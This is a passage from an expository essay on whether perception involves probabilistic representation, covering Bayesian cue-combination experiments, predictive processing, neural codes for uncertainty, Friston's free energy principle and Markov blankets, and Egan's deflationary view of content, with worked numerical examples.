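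### Testing for transfer

The vision scientists Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a stricter test. Someone who encodes probabilities, and has learned a prior and the reliability of the evidence separately, should be able to combine them without practice. Someone who relies on a table of learned responses would have to learn a new entry for the combination.

Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, describe an earlier success by Sato and Kording. People practised locating a target with one prior and two kinds of cue, one more reliable than the other. The prior then changed, and for 200 trials they saw only one kind of cue. When the other kind returned, without feedback, they immediately weighted it differently than before, though they had never practised using it with the new prior.

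Kiryakova and colleagues tried a harder version. Twenty-six people guessed the horizontal position of a hidden octopus from a cloud of eight dots. White and black octopuses tended to hide in different places, and one colour's position varied more than the other's. For three blocks of 300 trials, the dots had a standard deviation of either 0.6% or 3% of the screen's width. The experimenters then introduced clouds with a standard deviation of 6%. People should have given these less weight than the 3% clouds, but they gave both about the same weight.

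In a second experiment, people were told in the instructions that the two kinds of octopus differed in how much their positions varied. This time they gave the new clouds less weight, but still much more than the ideal observer would. People also gave the dots too much weight in a third experiment, which included all three kinds of cloud from the start.

This doesn't show that people lack probabilities, because someone who had not yet learned how much the octopuses' positions varied would also fail. But *Are we really Bayesian?* notes that people transferred well when the cue's reliability depended on something familiar from everyday life, such as visual contrast, or when they had already met the cue in training, and hardly at all when the cue was entirely new. Successful transfer might therefore reflect a brain that evolution has already fitted to common kinds of cue, rather than a general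 ability to calculate with probabilities.

### Realism and the as-if reading

The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends *realism* about the more successful Bayesian models. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla 2025), he argues that priors and posteriors are real mental states that cause perceptions and movements roughly as the models describe. His first argument is that we have reason to believe in these states because some Bayesian models explain a lot. Physicists believe in subatomic particles for the same kind of reason.

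One of his examples concerns how people use the visual scene moving past them to track their own movement. They tend to overshoot their target. According to the Bayesian model, this is because they have a prior that favours slow speeds, so they underestimate how far they have come. The prior should have more influence when the visual information is poor, and people do overshoot more then. A rival model, in which people gradually lose track of the distance they have covered, predicts that the quality of the information makes no difference.

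In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (Block 2018), Ned Block replies with an experiment on pea plants. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful, and more in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce. A rational agent that avoids risk in good times and takes risks in bad times would do the same. But plants have no nervous system, and nobody has found anything in them that represents uncertainty. Block thinks we should likewise take Bayesian models of perception to show only that the brain behaves as if it represented probabilities, until there is evidence that it does represent them.

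Rescorla agrees about the plants, comparing the case to Dennett's lectern. Nobody has proposed a prior for pea roots or drawn detailed predictions from one, whereas the models of motion perception make many accurate predictions. This is a good reply to the comparison with plants, but it leaves open whether another mechanism could explain the human results equally well.

His second argument, from *altered priors*, addresses that possibility. In an experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer, people moved along a path in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce the distance. Their answers drifted towards the average distance in that session, and the drift differed between sessions with mostly short and mostly long paths. Rescorla thinks this happens because people's priors change to match their recent experience. He argues that instrumentalists have no principled explanation, and that learning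 from rewards can't be the cause because people got no feedback after a few training trials. Block answers that whatever simulates a prior might also simulate a change of prior. Rescorla asks to see a specific model that does this.

The drift of people's estimates toward the average of past distances has a simple explanation that doesn't involve probabilities. Suppose an animal keeps a running average of past distances and always estimates a new one by moving two thirds of the way from that average to its current reading. Its answers will drift toward the session's average, even though it doesn't track how much the distances vary. A Bayesian animal would rely more on the average when the distances had varied less. So the drift shows that people store something about the past, but to show that they store a probability distribution, an experiment would have to change the variance while keeping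 the average the same.

Some critics, including Orlandi and the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, object that Bayesian models explain little because they don't explain where the priors come from. Rescorla replies that natural selection explained a great deal even though Darwin didn't know how heredity worked.

Williams and Drayson distinguish the question of whether a model describes only inputs and outputs, or also the mechanism between them, from the question of whether we should believe the model or merely use it. If these questions are separate, Colombo and Seriès cannot support instrumentalism just by pointing out that Ernst and Banks ignored mechanisms.

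### Predictive processing

Realists need to explain how a brain could carry out Bayesian inference. Predictive processing is the best-known proposal. According to this theory, the brain contains a *generative model* of how things in the world produce sensory signals. Each level of the brain's sensory systems sends the level below a prediction of its activity. The lower level sends back only the *prediction error*, the difference between its predicted and actual activity. The higher level then revises its estimate to reduce the error. An animal can also reduce errors by moving until its sensations match its predictions.

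*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes these errors as weighted by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The burrow example shows why this matters. Suppose the estimate starts at 10. At each step, the system adds the visual error divided by 2 and subtracts the departure from the prior divided by 4:

new estimate = old estimate + (16 − old estimate)/2 − (old estimate − 10)/4.

The first step gives 13, the second 13.75 and the third about 13.94. The estimate settles at 14, where the two weighted errors balance. If the visual variance is 4 and the weight changes to match, the same procedure settles at 13.

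So a simple circuit can reach the Bayesian answer without assigning a probability to every possible distance. But if its weights were fixed at 1/2 and 1/4, it would behave like the animal with the fixed rule, only more slowly. Evidence that the brain passes errors upwards would therefore not be enough to show that it represents uncertainty. The weights would also have to change with the reliability of the signals.

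Predictive processing might involve representations even if it does not involve probabilities. Gładziejewski (2016) argues that generative models work much as maps do, and so meet the conditions for structural representation. Suppose a brain has one variable for the brightness of the lighting, another for the paleness of a surface, and a third, which depends on both, for the light reaching the eye. These dependencies match the causal relations in the world. The model guides action and can produce predictions without input from its target, and the brain can detect the model's mistakes through prediction errors.

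In *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, Kiefer and Hohwy build on this idea and propose two measures of misrepresentation. The first compares the answer the system reaches with the one its own model implies. If the model implies a distance of 14 metres but the system stops at 13, we can identify the error without knowing where the burrow is. The second compares the system's answer with the facts. Both are needed, because a system that followed its model perfectly would score well on the first measure even if the model was badly wrong about the world.

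In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Facchin (2021) replies that nobody has adequately justified the claim that these models are structural representations. One reason for caution does not depend on the details of his argument. A scientist can draw the model of lighting and surfaces as three circles joined by two arrows, and the drawing will match the causal structure. But the claim is about neurons, and a network could compute the right estimates even if no relations among its parts matched those among lighting, surface and eye. Defenders of the map view would have to find matching relations in the brain and show that the brain uses them, because the behaviour of the whole system does not establish either point.

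### How neurons might carry uncertainty

Neuroscientists have mainly considered two kinds of code. In a *probabilistic population code*, the spike counts of a group of neurons specify a distribution. Suppose that neurons preferring 12, 14 and 16 metres fire 5, 10 and 5 spikes. In a simple version that Rescorla describes, the mean of the distribution is the average of the preferred values weighted by spike count, which here is 14 metres. The variance falls as the total spike count rises, so doubling every count would halve the variance without changing the mean. In a *sampling code*, the activity at each moment is one value drawn from the distribution, such as 13, then 15, then 14. The more uncertain the brain is, the more its activity varies.

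*An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) treats the choice between such codes as unsettled and covers how to design experiments that could settle it. Typically, early sensory areas encode only the likelihood under the population code, with the prior encoded in later areas, while under the sampling code early sensory areas encode the posterior. The test is whether an animal's expectations change its early sensory responses. In the burrow example, early sensory activity would indicate 16 metres under the population code, whatever the animal expected, and 14 metres under the sampling code.

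Brain recordings seem to support the idea that brains encode uncertainty in some form. Van Bergen and colleagues scanned people's visual cortex while showing them striped patterns at various angles. For each trial, they calculated how much uncertainty the brain activity left about the angle. When this uncertainty was higher, people's reports of the same angle varied more and were more biased, as if the visual system relied more on prior expectations when sensory information was less certain.

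Block interprets these findings differently. Neurons that respond most strongly to vertical lines also respond to lines tilted by 30 degrees, yet a vertical line doesn't look at all tilted. He suggests that groups of neurons compete, and that we experience only the result. What van Bergen and colleagues call uncertainty could equally be the degree of competition. That competition need not represent a probability, just as nothing in a wrestling match represents the stronger wrestler's chance of winning.

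Block concedes, however, that the degree of competition could count as an *implicit* representation of uncertainty. Rescorla claims only that brains encode probabilities implicitly, since no brain could list a probability for every possible distance. Their views are therefore closer than the labels "realist" and "instrumentalist" suggest, but they still disagree about whether anything in the brain functions as a prior and combines with a likelihood.

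Disagreements of this kind led to a joint article by two supporters of probabilistic perception and two sceptics, Block among them. Rahnev, Block and colleagues (2021) report substantial disagreement even about what the claim means and how to test it. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, explain part of the difficulty. The angle of a line is a fact about the world, so an experimenter can set it. Uncertainty about the angle is a fact about the observer, and the experimenter has to estimate it from the picture or from what the observer does. They propose four criteria, all matters of degree:

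- **Sensitivity.** The activity changes when the uncertainty changes.
- **Specificity.** It still does so when other features are constant. A faint picture makes people less certain, so activity that seems to follow uncertainty may only follow contrast.
- **Invariance.** It does not change with irrelevant features while the uncertainty stays the same.
- **Functionality.** It affects behaviour, for instance how much weight someone gives to one source of information over another.

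The most demanding test combines specificity with functionality. Experimenters show the same picture many times and check whether the uncertainty they read from the brain still predicts what the observer does. Because the picture doesn't change, it can't explain the connection. An earlier experiment by Edgar Walker's group came close to this test. The uncertainty they read from monkeys' primary visual cortex helped account for the animals' choices, even when they controlled for the picture. Attention might still explain such a result, because it varies from moment to moment and could affect both the neurons and the choice.

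### Networks that behave well without probabilities

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, warn against the "readout fallacy" of concluding that the brain has calculated a posterior because a decoder can find it in neural activity. The raw signals from the senses contain all the information needed to calculate the posterior, so a powerful enough decoder can find it in almost any activity that preserves those signals. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore add a requirement of *minimality*, that a group of neurons that encodes a posterior should also have discarded the details of the input that don't affect it.

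Kalburge and Lengyel tested this on artificial neural networks doing a simplified version of the task of combining sight and touch. Each network received signals from two groups of 50 simulated neurons, whose overall activity varied from trial to trial, as a cue's reliability might. The networks were trained only to give a good estimate, and most came to perform well. Kalburge and Lengyel then trained further networks to recover both the correct posterior and the original signals from each network's middle layer. These recovered the posterior fairly well, but they also recovered the signals, much as they could from a network that simply copied its input, so the middle layer had rearranged the signals without reducing them to a posterior.

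Kalburge and Lengyel also show that part of a network that merely copies its inputs transfers to a new task as well as a trained part does. This weakens an earlier result from Orhan and Ma, who had frozen part of a network trained on two cues and connected it to a network with a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues well, which looked like evidence that the frozen part encoded uncertainty.

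Minimality is arguably too strict, since a weather forecaster who keeps the raw measurements still has a forecast. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker standard, which lets a network keep extra information as long as a simple weighted sum of its activity gives the posterior. The networks did not consistently meet this standard either. Networks that had to track a changing quantity also performed well without encoding its posterior by either standard.

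These networks show that near-optimal behaviour, and even one kind of transfer, can occur without a probabilistic code, though they are small and artificial and so provide no direct evidence about brains. They also weaken the evidence from early visual cortex. Because that area preserves much of its input, a decoder might find a posterior there that the brain never calculated. The monkey experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because it connects the decoded uncertainty to the animals' choices.

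### When a probability is wrong

A probability can count as part of a state's content only if it can be inaccurate. Shea gives the example of an internal state that occurs when objects cross the centre of an animal's view. In the past, their speeds averaged 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 10, and using the state in a way that suited this distribution led to rewards. Shea says that the state then represents that distribution. If the objects later average 95 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 15, the animal's actions will go wrong more often. The gap between the represented and actual distributions should help to explain how often they go wrong, or by how much.

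The philosopher Steven Gross points out that the state may instead represent only that an object is moving at a certain speed, and the probability may belong to the *manner* in which it represents this. When someone is 70% confident that it will rain, for example, the content is just that it will rain, and the confidence is not itself true or false. Shea tentatively suggests treating probabilities as content where their match with the world explains success and failure, and as manner elsewhere. He also takes seriously the possibility that there is no definite answer as to which applies in states simpler than thoughts, because nothing in them corresponds to the difference between thinking about a probability and being unsure.

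## The free energy principle and beliefs ascribed by the mathematics

Recordings could show that a monkey's visual cortex does not encode uncertainty. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a far more general idea, the *free energy principle*, which does not seem to need support from recordings. According to the principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it held probabilistic beliefs about its surroundings and updated them approximately by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are real, every living thing represents the world. But they may exist only in the scientist's description, in which case the principle could be correct even though the things it describes have no beliefs.

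### From persisting to inferring

The construction starts from the fact that living things keep to a small range of conditions. A fish's body could in principle be frozen, boiled or dry, but while the fish is alive it is nearly always wet and at a moderate temperature. Suppose we knew the probability p(b) of finding a system in each state b over the long run. The *surprisal* of a state is

−ln p(b),

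where ln is the natural logarithm. Surprisal is low for states that are typical of the system and high for rare ones. A fish on a riverbank is in a state of high surprisal, whether or not it feels surprised. The long-run average of surprisal is entropy, which measures how widely a system's states spread out, so a system that keeps to its usual states keeps its average surprisal low.

Friston treats such a system as being in a *nonequilibrium steady state*. The probabilities of its states stay the same, but only because it keeps exchanging energy and matter with its surroundings. Coffee that has cooled to room temperature is also steady, but it is at equilibrium, which for a living thing would mean death.

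The next ingredient is a boundary. Let η (eta) stand for the external states, μ (mu) for the internal states and b for the states in between. The states in between form a *Markov blanket* if

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b).

Once you know the state of the blanket, you can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside, or about the inside from the outside. The two still affect each other, but only through the blanket. Its *sensory* states carry influence inwards, and its *active* states carry it outwards. Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, give the example of a cell, whose membrane can act as the blanket.

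For each state of the blanket there is an average external state, η̂, and an average internal state, μ̂. Suppose that a smooth function σ (sigma) turns the internal average into the external one:

η̂ = σ(μ̂).

Someone who knew σ could then work out the average external state from the system's internal state. If we add the spread around that average, the internal state determines a probability distribution over external states, q(η). Friston and his colleagues call q a "belief". Pezzulo and Sims warn against confusing this technical term for a probability distribution with the beliefs of everyday psychology.

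Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, present the function σ as a consequence of having a blanket. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots* (2026) lists it as a further condition, which is safer, because σ cannot exist if the external average varies with the state of the blanket while the internal average stays the same.

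*Variational free energy* combines surprisal with a measure of how good the "belief" is:

F = −ln p(b) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)].

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from the distribution of external states that actually goes with b:

D[q ‖ p] = ∫ q(η) ln [q(η) / p(η | b)] dη.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprisal. Constant, Clark and Friston (2021) explain in *Representation Wars* why F is used in place of surprisal. Calculating p(b) directly means adding up the joint probability of b and each possible external cause, and there may be a near infinite number of causes. F can be rearranged as the average, under q, of ln q(η) − ln p(η, b), which does not contain p(b). The name "free energy" comes from an analogy with physics, but F is not a physical energy, as *Nonequilibrium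 physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out.

Random disturbances keep pushing the system towards less typical states. For the probabilities of its states to stay the same, its average motion must carry it back towards more probable states, which have lower surprisal. When q matches the true distribution, F equals the surprisal, so we can describe the same motion as lowering F. Internal changes that lower F bring q closer to the distribution of external states given b, as approximate Bayesian inference does. Active states can lower F by altering b, as when an overheated lizard moves into the shade. Friston calls this combination of perceiving and acting *active inference*.

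### A warm stone

The derivation doesn't involve nerves, goals or natural selection, so a few numbers should be enough to illustrate it. Suppose that all the distributions are bell curves and that b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. For any given b, the external state varies around b with a variance of 1, and the internal state varies around half of b. The noise in the external state is independent of the noise in the internal state, so b is a Markov blanket.

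| Blanket state b | Average external state | Average internal state | Internal average doubled | Surprisal of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.61 |

The external average is always twice the internal average, so σ is multiplication by 2. When b is 4, the internal average is 2, which fixes a "belief" that the external state is 4, give or take 1, and this is exactly right.

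Now suppose that b has just risen to 4 and the internal average, m, has only reached 1.5. (Strictly, the function σ links averages that have already settled. Letting m lag behind shows what lowering F amounts to.) The "belief" is a bell curve centred on 3, while the true one is centred on 4. For two bell curves with a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, here 0.5, so F is 3.61 + 0.5 = 4.11. In general,

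F = 3.61 + (2m − 4)² / 2,

and the slope of this curve is 4(m − 2). A system that slides down the slope ends up at m = 2, where its "belief" is correct.

A stone lying in the sun fits these numbers. Let η be the strength of the sunlight, b the temperature of the stone's surface and μ the temperature of its core, each measured in suitable units as a departure from its usual value. The underside of the stone rests on cool ground, so the core warms by only half as much as the surface. If the sunlight changes slowly enough for the core to keep up, the surface screens the core from the sun in the way a blanket requires. The core also approaches its resting temperature at a rate proportional to its distance from it:

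rate of change of m = −k(m − 2), for some constant k.

That is −k/4 times the slope of F, so as the stone warms up, its free energy falls just as an ideal reasoner's would.

It is hard to accept that the stone's core believes that it is sunny. One reason is that nothing in the stone uses the core's temperature, so it has no consumer. Another is that the relation runs both ways. Halving the average sunlight gives the average core temperature, so by the same argument the sunlight has a "belief" about the stone. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* accepts this consequence and describes a thing's environment as an agent that models the thing. Mutual information is symmetric in the same way, which was a reason for denying that it amounts to representation.

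The example also gives no basis for saying that the core is lastingly wrong. Suppose a change in the air alters the relation between sun and surface, so that b = 4 now goes with an average external state of 5. The core still settles at 2. If we keep doubling, its "belief" is 4, which is wrong. But the mathematics equally allows a new function, multiplication by 2.5, which gives the same core temperature a correct "belief" of 5. To say that the core is in error, we need a reason to keep the old function. Past selection or learning might supply one in an animal, but a blanket and a steady state do not.

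### The semantics that Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito propose

Some defenders of the principle think it nevertheless explains intentionality. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) start from the observation that living creatures act as if they had beliefs about the world, and offer an account of what acting this way consists in.

Their account applies *information geometry*, which measures distances between probability distributions, to a living system in two ways. An *intrinsic* geometry measures how far the system has moved among its own possible internal configurations, and an *extrinsic* geometry measures how far it has moved among distributions over external states. In the worked example, m rises from 1.5 to 2. In the intrinsic description, this is a change inside the system, while in the extrinsic description it is a change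 from a "belief" centred on 3 to one centred on 4. Given a steady state and a Markov blanket, both descriptions are available and correct. They therefore argue that a description of the system's physics always comes with a semantics, which can be derived without using semantic terms.

They adapt Egan's account, on which mathematical content does the explaining and content about the world is a gloss. For Egan, the gloss connects the internal states to the surroundings, but they think the extrinsic geometry makes this connection mathematically.

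The resulting view differs from the usual idea of a neural representation. Its proponents count all the internal states of the organism as vehicles of representation, so they replace "neural" with "phenotypic" representations. They suggest that the organism has something more like a set of categories for sorting its sensations than a picture of its surroundings. They also say that these "beliefs" are not propositional. Unlike the belief that it is raining, a probability distribution over external states has no truth condition.

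This last concession matters less than it may seem. A map, for example, can be accurate or inaccurate without being true or false. Shea's example of a state that represents a distribution of speeds shows how a distribution could count as inaccurate. If Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito could show that living systems have states like that, that would be enough for misrepresentation.

They also make a more problematic concession by describing the external states in the model as "fictive", meaning that these states are the organism's guesses about the causes of its sensations and need not correspond to anything real. Some of our own ideas, such as that of a ghost, also correspond to nothing real. But if all the external states exist only relative to the model, it is unclear what a mistaken "belief" would fail to match. As the last section explained, Kiefer and Hohwy's proposal needed a comparison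 with the facts as well as within the model.

Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito list misrepresentation as an unresolved issue. They suggest that F might help, because a high value means that a hypothesis fits the sensory data badly and another might fit better. In the worked example, though, F was high when the internal average was 1.5 and fell as the core warmed, so if a high F were enough for misrepresentation, a stone would misrepresent the weather every morning before it warmed up.

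They call their position both an organism-centred fictionalism and a nuanced realism. The two labels are hard to reconcile, and critics have attacked both the realism and the use of the mathematics to support it.

### Whose model is it?

The philosopher Thomas van Es argues that writers on the free energy principle confuse models that scientists make of organisms with models that organisms have. He objects to a line of reasoning that goes roughly as follows:

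1. An organism keeps to its usual states.
2. In mathematical terms, it keeps its surprisal low.
3. Keeping surprisal low is equivalent to lowering variational free energy.
4. Lowering variational free energy is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference.
5. So the organism makes inferences about its surroundings.

Steps 2 to 4 replace one mathematical description with another. If the steps are correct, scientists may describe the organism in any of these ways, but it does not follow that the organism carries out the process in the last description. Searle's falling stone likewise fits a formula without calculating anything.

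Van Es accepts that the statistical relations are real. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, and a person can use them to work out how old it is, but that does not mean the tree has a model of its age. He also thinks a literal reading of the principle would count far too many things as modellers, including pairs of pendulums and the environment itself. He therefore favours instrumentalism about the principle, as Colombo and Seriès do about Bayesian models of perception.

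Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, reply that instrumentalists hold realism to too strict a standard. In their view, instrumentalists assume that realism requires literally true descriptions, and conclude that realism about scientific models must be false because models distort and simplify. They call this the *literalist fallacy*. Scientific realists have always accepted that models are only approximately or partly true. Galileo reasoned about frictionless planes, and the nineteenth-century engineer Sadi Carnot described a perfectly reversible engine. No such plane or engine exists, but we can still learn something about real ones from the models.

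On this view, variational free energy is an idealization, like the frictionless plane. Organisms keep their surprisal low without literally calculating or lowering free energy, but a model in which they lower it helps us understand how they do so. Kirchhoff and colleagues also quote the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who defends a more literal reading. He says a system literally does "approximate inference" if its states come close to those that exact calculation would give it, whether or not it calculates with probabilities.

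The reply is right that idealisation doesn't refute realism, but van Es's main complaint was different. He asks whether a mathematical equivalence can show that an organism has a model, which one could ask even of a perfectly accurate description. The comparison with Galileo doesn't answer this question. A realist about frictionless planes believes in real planes, which are roughly like them. The corresponding realist about organisms believes that they stay within their usual states, which van Es accepts. The core of the warm stone counts as performing "approximate inference" in Hohwy's sense as soon as its temperature reaches 2.

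A realist about the principle therefore need not be a realist about representations. Kirchhoff and Robertson, for example, argued in an earlier paper that the divergence in the formula for F measures only how two things vary together, so it cannot measure misrepresentation (reported in Pezzulo and Sims).

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a response to Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston explains that "as if" marks a mathematical equivalence, which more than one interpretation can fit. He compares it with saying that the moon moves as if it were a sphere. This involves no approximation for an astronomer calculating the moon's orbit, although someone planning to land there needs to know about the craters. He thinks an inferential description of the brain can likewise be exact at a suitable scale.

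The comparison shows that "as if" need not mean "not really". But an equivalence supports both descriptions equally. Kirchhoff and colleagues quote an earlier remark in which Friston asks whether self-organisation approximates Bayesian inference or Bayesian inference approximates self-organisation. If the mathematics fits both answers, the claim that an organism really makes inferences needs another kind of evidence.

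### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Van Es questions the step from the mathematics to inference. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) question an earlier step, the claim that an organism has a Markov blanket. The American computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with networks of variables, and Bruineberg and colleagues explain them with a version of his example.

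A burglar or a cat can cause movement in your house. Movement can set off the alarm, and so can a power surge. If the alarm rings, your neighbours Gloria and John may phone you. The variables that matter for working out whether there was movement are its possible causes (burglar and cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). Once you know all four, a call from Gloria gives you no more information about the movement. These four variables are the movement's Markov blanket. The blanket is a feature of the network of variables you use to reason about the house, not a physical part of the house.

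Friston uses the term *Markov blanket* for a boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a *Friston blanket* and Pearl's version a *Pearl blanket*. They trace the change in meaning largely to a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it*. Particles move in a simulated fluid and affect one another at short range through mechanical and electrochemical forces. The simulation prevents a third of them from exerting electrochemical forces on the others. After a while the particles form a blob.

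Friston then tabulated which particles affected which, and chose the eight most densely connected as the internal states. The blanket consisted of the particles that influenced these eight, the particles they influenced, and any others that influenced the same particles as they did. In a picture of the blob, the blanket surrounds the eight particles like a cell membrane.

According to Bruineberg and colleagues, several choices produced this result. Friston stipulated which particles were internal. The table included electrochemical influences but left out mechanical ones, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a different table. The spatial arrangement is also unsurprising in a dense blob whose particles affect only their neighbours. They think Friston mistook a feature of the map for a feature of the territory, like expecting to find contour lines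 on a mountain.

Defenders of the free energy principle can use Pearl blankets, which are a respectable tool but have no interesting consequences for the nature of life or mind, or Friston blankets, which might have such consequences. If they choose Friston blankets, they have to argue, on grounds other than the mathematics, that organisms have them.

In one of the article's 35 commentaries, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about what exists from a merely instrumental use of blankets. But they think that a sharp division between instrumental and realist readings overlooks a continuum between them. Kirchhoff and colleagues also reject the choice between the two. They say that a scientist can use the blanket to represent a real boundary indirectly, without claiming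 that the boundary *is* a mathematical object. Models always need interpreting, as a scale model of a bridge does, but this doesn't make the interpretation arbitrary.

That seems correct about boundaries. A cell has a membrane, and a blanket may describe fairly well what the membrane does. How well it does so is a factual question, and some recent work treats it as one. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that most of the literature assumes that a blanket exists and where it lies, and develops algorithms to detect blankets instead. An algorithm that found a cell's boundary from the way its parts behave over time would partly answer the complaint about the eight hand-picked particles.

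*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots* treats the blanket as a condition that a system might fail to meet, and sets out a test on simulated chemical spots that grow and divide. It also cites the "Markov blanket trick" objection, that anyone who may impose a blanket after the fact can redescribe any process as inference, which makes the claims hard to falsify. Testing for blankets answers part of this objection, since some proposed boundaries could turn out to be wrong. But the stone also passed the test, so although a system with a genuine blanket is separate from its surroundings in a certain statistical sense, we need some further reason to ascribe beliefs to it.

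*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* offers a more ambitious defence. It argues that the principle involves two models, one belonging to the scientist and one embodied in the organism, and that the mathematics distinguishes them. On this view, the scientist is mapping something that itself acts like a map, so describing the organism as a modeller does not confuse the map with the territory.

The paper also says that we need not suppose the system literally performs inference. It says that anything coupled to something else models it in a "very trivial sense", because one can estimate the state of one from the other, and it suggests that "estimator" may be a better word than "belief". This position is consistent, even when applied to the stone. But if a cell models its surroundings in the same sense as a stone does, the principle has not shown that cells represent anything in the sense that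 philosophers dispute.

The paper also describes the principle as mathematics with no empirical content, which can no more be falsified than calculus can. Andrews, a philosopher of science, likewise separates the principle, as a modelling framework, from the particular models people build with it. The models can be right or wrong about real systems. If this view of the principle is right, we should expect evidence about representation to come from the models and from experiments that test them.

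### Planning, pendulums and strange particles

Constant, Clark and Friston use such models to propose a truce in the debate over representation. They count a process as representational if it is about something else and has satisfaction conditions with respect to that thing. They then examine a model of a brain that perceives and plans. A sensation of red might come from a jacket, a car or a traffic light, and the brain has to work out which. For the person to cross the road safely, the brain also has to predict what would happen if they stepped out now or waited.

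In the model, the brain scores each possible sequence of actions by the free energy it expects to result. The score favors actions likely to lead to preferred outcomes, such as reaching the other side of a road, and actions likely to reduce uncertainty, such as looking both ways. Calculating it requires the model's estimates of hidden states, so Constant and colleagues classify this pathway as representational. They say that the same kind of model also allows non-representational pathways, so both sides in what they call the "representation wars" are right about some of what the brain does.

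The truce that Constant and colleagues propose assumes that active inference is a suitable theory of the brain, so their conclusion applies to real brains only if those brains work as the model does. They also need to show that the estimates have satisfaction conditions. They argue that the estimates do because a smaller divergence from the true distribution is better than a larger one. But the divergence also shrinks as the stone warms, and we do not think that the stone is doing better. A smaller divergence is presumably better for a person crossing a road because they use the estimate to avoid cars. The use of the estimates in choosing actions, more than the shrinking divergence, makes this pathway look representational.

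Pezzulo and Sims think that whether the free energy principle involves representations depends on which idea of representation someone starts with, so they do not try to settle the question. They distinguish four aspects of representations that people may have in mind. Some writers look for internal states that are separate from what lies outside, and a Markov blanket provides these. Others want internal states whose structure resembles that of their targets, and argue about whether the generative model or q has such a structure. Others ask about content, for instance whether a model describes the environment or only the sensory results of acting. Still others want states that the system can use when the target is absent.

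The same feature can be used to argue for or against representation. To bring about a goal by active inference, a system must expect that the goal is already being met. On this account, you raise your arm because your brain predicts a raised arm and then acts to make the prediction come true. Some writers treat the prediction as a useful misrepresentation. Others take it as a sign that these states are not meant to be accurate, and that representation is the wrong idea. It may be simpler to say that the prediction works like a command, which is satisfied if the arm goes up and is not inaccurate beforehand.

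Clear cases are easiest to tell apart by whether a system can use a state when the state's target is absent. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually fall into step. Each has a Markov blanket, and the state of each can serve as an estimate of the other's. Bruineberg and colleagues suggested in an earlier paper that the same kind of synchrony could explain, without appeal to representation, how organisms fit their surroundings. Pezzulo and Sims object that pendulums can synchronise but "cannot select which pendulum they want to synchronise with". An animal that plans compares the results of actions it has not taken, so its states must concern situations that are not affecting it.

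Kirchhoff and others distinguished *mere* active inference, as in pendulums, from *adaptive* active inference, in which a system selects among possible actions by their expected results. They regarded both as non-representational. But as Pezzulo and Sims observe, they did not explain how a system could select actions this way without representing the possible results.

Friston and colleagues drew finer distinctions in a 2023 paper, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, where "particle" means anything with a blanket, however large. *Inert* particles have no active states, while *active* particles do. *Strange* particles are active particles whose active states influence their internal states only indirectly, through their senses, so the mathematics describes them as inferring their own actions as well as the state of their surroundings. The paper suggests that strange particles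 may be the right kind for describing sentient behaviour.

These distinctions answer part of the complaint that the principle treats everything alike. The warm stone has no active states that regulate its temperature, so it falls at the bottom of the scale, while an animal that has to sense its own movements falls near the top. But the scale sorts things by which states influence which, and it is an open question whether anything in that pattern makes a state about its surroundings. A simple robot that could register its own wheels turning only through a camera might count as strange. Whether it believes that it is moving would depend on how it uses the camera's signal, such as whether it can compare possible routes before taking one. The classification does not cover that.

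## Deflationary accounts: content as the scientist's description

Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito adapted Frances Egan's account of content to the free energy principle, but Egan's view is more modest. She thinks that scientists attribute content about the world to brain states, for good reasons, as a gloss on their findings, and that the equations themselves don't give those states any such content.

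Egan makes three main claims in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. Calling a state a representation of a coffee cup does not presuppose a special relation between the state and the cup. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. People always attribute content for some purpose of their own.

### What belongs to the theory

One of her main examples is the theory of early vision that the British neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Suppose that the light falling on eight neighbouring points of the retina has these intensities, and that the row continues in the same way at both ends:

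10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50.

The system first smooths the row, so that random flickers matter less. A simple way to do this is to replace each value by an average of itself, counted twice, and its two neighbours:

10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50.

It then adds each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value:

0, 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0, 0.

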